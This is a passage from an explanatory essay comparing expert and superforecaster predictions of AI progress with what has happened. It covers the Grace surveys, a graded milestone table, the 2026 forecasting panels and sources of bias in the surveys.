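The hard cases are probably the more important difference, because respondents gave very late dates for particular jobs even when this contradicted their other answers. In 2016 the group forecast that machines would do every task in 45 years, but its forecasts for the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. In 2023 respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs as likely to be among the last automated. Three years later, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added to its products and internal systems.

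A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for fixed years, such as ten years ahead, and their combined answers reached 50% at 34 years away.

A third approach resembled Hanson's question about how far each subfield had come. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, whereas Hanson's informal version had implied centuries.

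Neither of the two main questions separates narrow AI from general AI. Grace and colleagues meant "high-level machine intelligence" to capture general AI, but a thousand specialised machines would also satisfy the definition. So the 2047 forecast is for the year when AI of some kind can do everything, and doesn't show which kind respondents had in mind.

One more round followed in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

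### How the milestones turned out

The single-task forecasts are better evidence than the forecasts of general AI, because many of the tasks now have results. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded all 32 original milestones with the help of other judges. The rows below marked with his name use those grades, and the last column gives the basis for the others. Each forecast year is 2016 plus the published median number of years forecast in 2016.

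| Milestone | Forecast | Met | What met it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | specialised: Pluribus | Alexander's judges agreed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | no | specialised AlphaStar came closest | ranked above 99.8% of players, not all |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they have had | 2034 | no | nothing yet | AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games |
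| Match a human novice at a random new computer game within ten minutes | 2028 | partly, 2026 | general-purpose: GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 | specialised: probably Whisper | Alexander |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | about 2024 | general-purpose language models | quality of current translations |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2021 | language model trained further on code: probably Codex | Alexander |
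| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | general-purpose: ChatGPT | Alexander |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | language model trained further on mathematics: DeepSeekMath-V2 | 118 of 120 points on the 2024 paper |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | mostly, 2026 | general-purpose: OpenAI's models | hundreds of new results |

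The grades for poker, transcription, Python and the essay are Alexander's. The transcription grade is doubtful because he lists the task as done in one table and not done in another. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, but it beat professionals of that standard. The translation grade is a judgement, and the bar is fairly low because AI is compared with someone who speaks both languages but has never worked as a translator. The best human score on the Putnam paper that DeepSeekMath-V2 took was 90.

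Two milestones are only partly met. GPT-6 Astra outplayed the typical newcomer at ARC-AGI-3, but that test consists of small puzzle games, and the milestone covers any computer game, including difficult ones. The theorem milestone requires a system to think up the theorems as well as prove them, and OpenAI's results least clearly satisfy the first requirement.

Specialised systems were first at two of the ten tasks. Language models with extra training in one field were first at another two, and general-purpose models at four, counting the partial successes. The other two tasks remain open.

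Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT had met five of the original 32 milestones by itself. Grace and colleagues had called the milestones "narrow", and in 2016 it was natural to expect a separate program for each. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern in paid work, where models improved across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in small groups of tasks. A task can therefore stop being an opportunity for narrow AI even if no narrow system ever did it.

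The tally depends on which ten tasks are counted. The list leans towards language and games, which machine-learning researchers were already working on, and has only a few physical tasks. Respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by 2022 and to assemble any Lego set by 2024, and neither had happened when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. General-purpose models have had much less effect on physical tasks like these.

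The forecasts were worst for mathematics, where AI succeeded 25 years earlier than expected at the Putnam and about 33 years earlier at proving theorems. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a harder task, solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents expected AI to do this about 20 years later than writing a bestselling novel. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* reports that three years after that survey, Levent Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems.

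Forecasters were too optimistic about some games. They expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2019, but it still hadn't in 2023.

By Alexander's count, the 2016 forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for another six, a result he at first thought remarkably good. The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than expected, and respondents had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of coming so early. They forecast 2027 for poker, a milestone Pluribus had reached three years before the survey.

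Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded. If they always answered "six years" for a task that seemed hard but not impossible, they would have forecast 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then did the task in 2023, the first forecast would be off by one year and the second by five, although both groups reasoned in the same way. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, about half the shift his explanation implies.

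The 2022 respondents were poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This result matters most for the title question, because people who can't predict which of two single tasks will come first are unlikely to be good at predicting whether the last specialised system will come before the first general one.

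### Panels from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

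The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expected year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance by roughly 2057.

The same people expected AI to master single tasks much sooner. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median superforecaster said 2028. If both sets of forecasts are right, AI will be able to do a day's programming about 20 years before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. That would leave plenty of time for AI to spread through separate tasks, although the systems doing the programming are general-purpose models.

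The task forecasts already look slow. The experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. In an earlier round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of those problems soon after that round closed.

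*Introducing LEAP* said the panel's average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any software engineer and develop new cancer cures by itself. The experts had actually forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. An expert who was certain of rapid progress but expected most of the panel to deny it could have answered 23%. The institute later corrected its wording.

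Forecasters outside the panel often expect AGI much sooner. In a survey about 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, the median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that these forecasters were about right on test scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue.

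In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human team. Grace's respondents in 2016 had expected AI to do this job several decades after it could drive trucks and work in shops. If AI masters AI research first, it could speed up its own development while most of the other jobs on Grace's list still need people, as in Davidson's model.

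### Who answers, and how wrong they have been

In 2023, 15% of the people Grace's team contacted responded, down from 21% in 2016. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic vaguely. They found that people in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to respond. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts and campaigners can't account for most of the answers. The same figure also suggests that many respondents made up their forecasts on the spot.

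Forecasts vary a lot with who is asked. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave dates roughly half as far away as people at two broader AI conferences, after allowing for job, region and sex. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to attend a conference on human-level AI, so a survey's results depend partly on where it is conducted.

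The forecasts also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement. This may be why Alexander gives 2023 as the 2016 forecast for the history essay, which makes the experts exactly right, while the published median is 2026.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

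One exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. By November, their group thought that AI was speeding up research sooner than the scenario had described.

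One year of good forecasts isn't yet enough to show who is right about general AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025 slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Both groups can expect the same test scores next year and still disagree by decades about how long the remaining work will take after AI has passed the tests.
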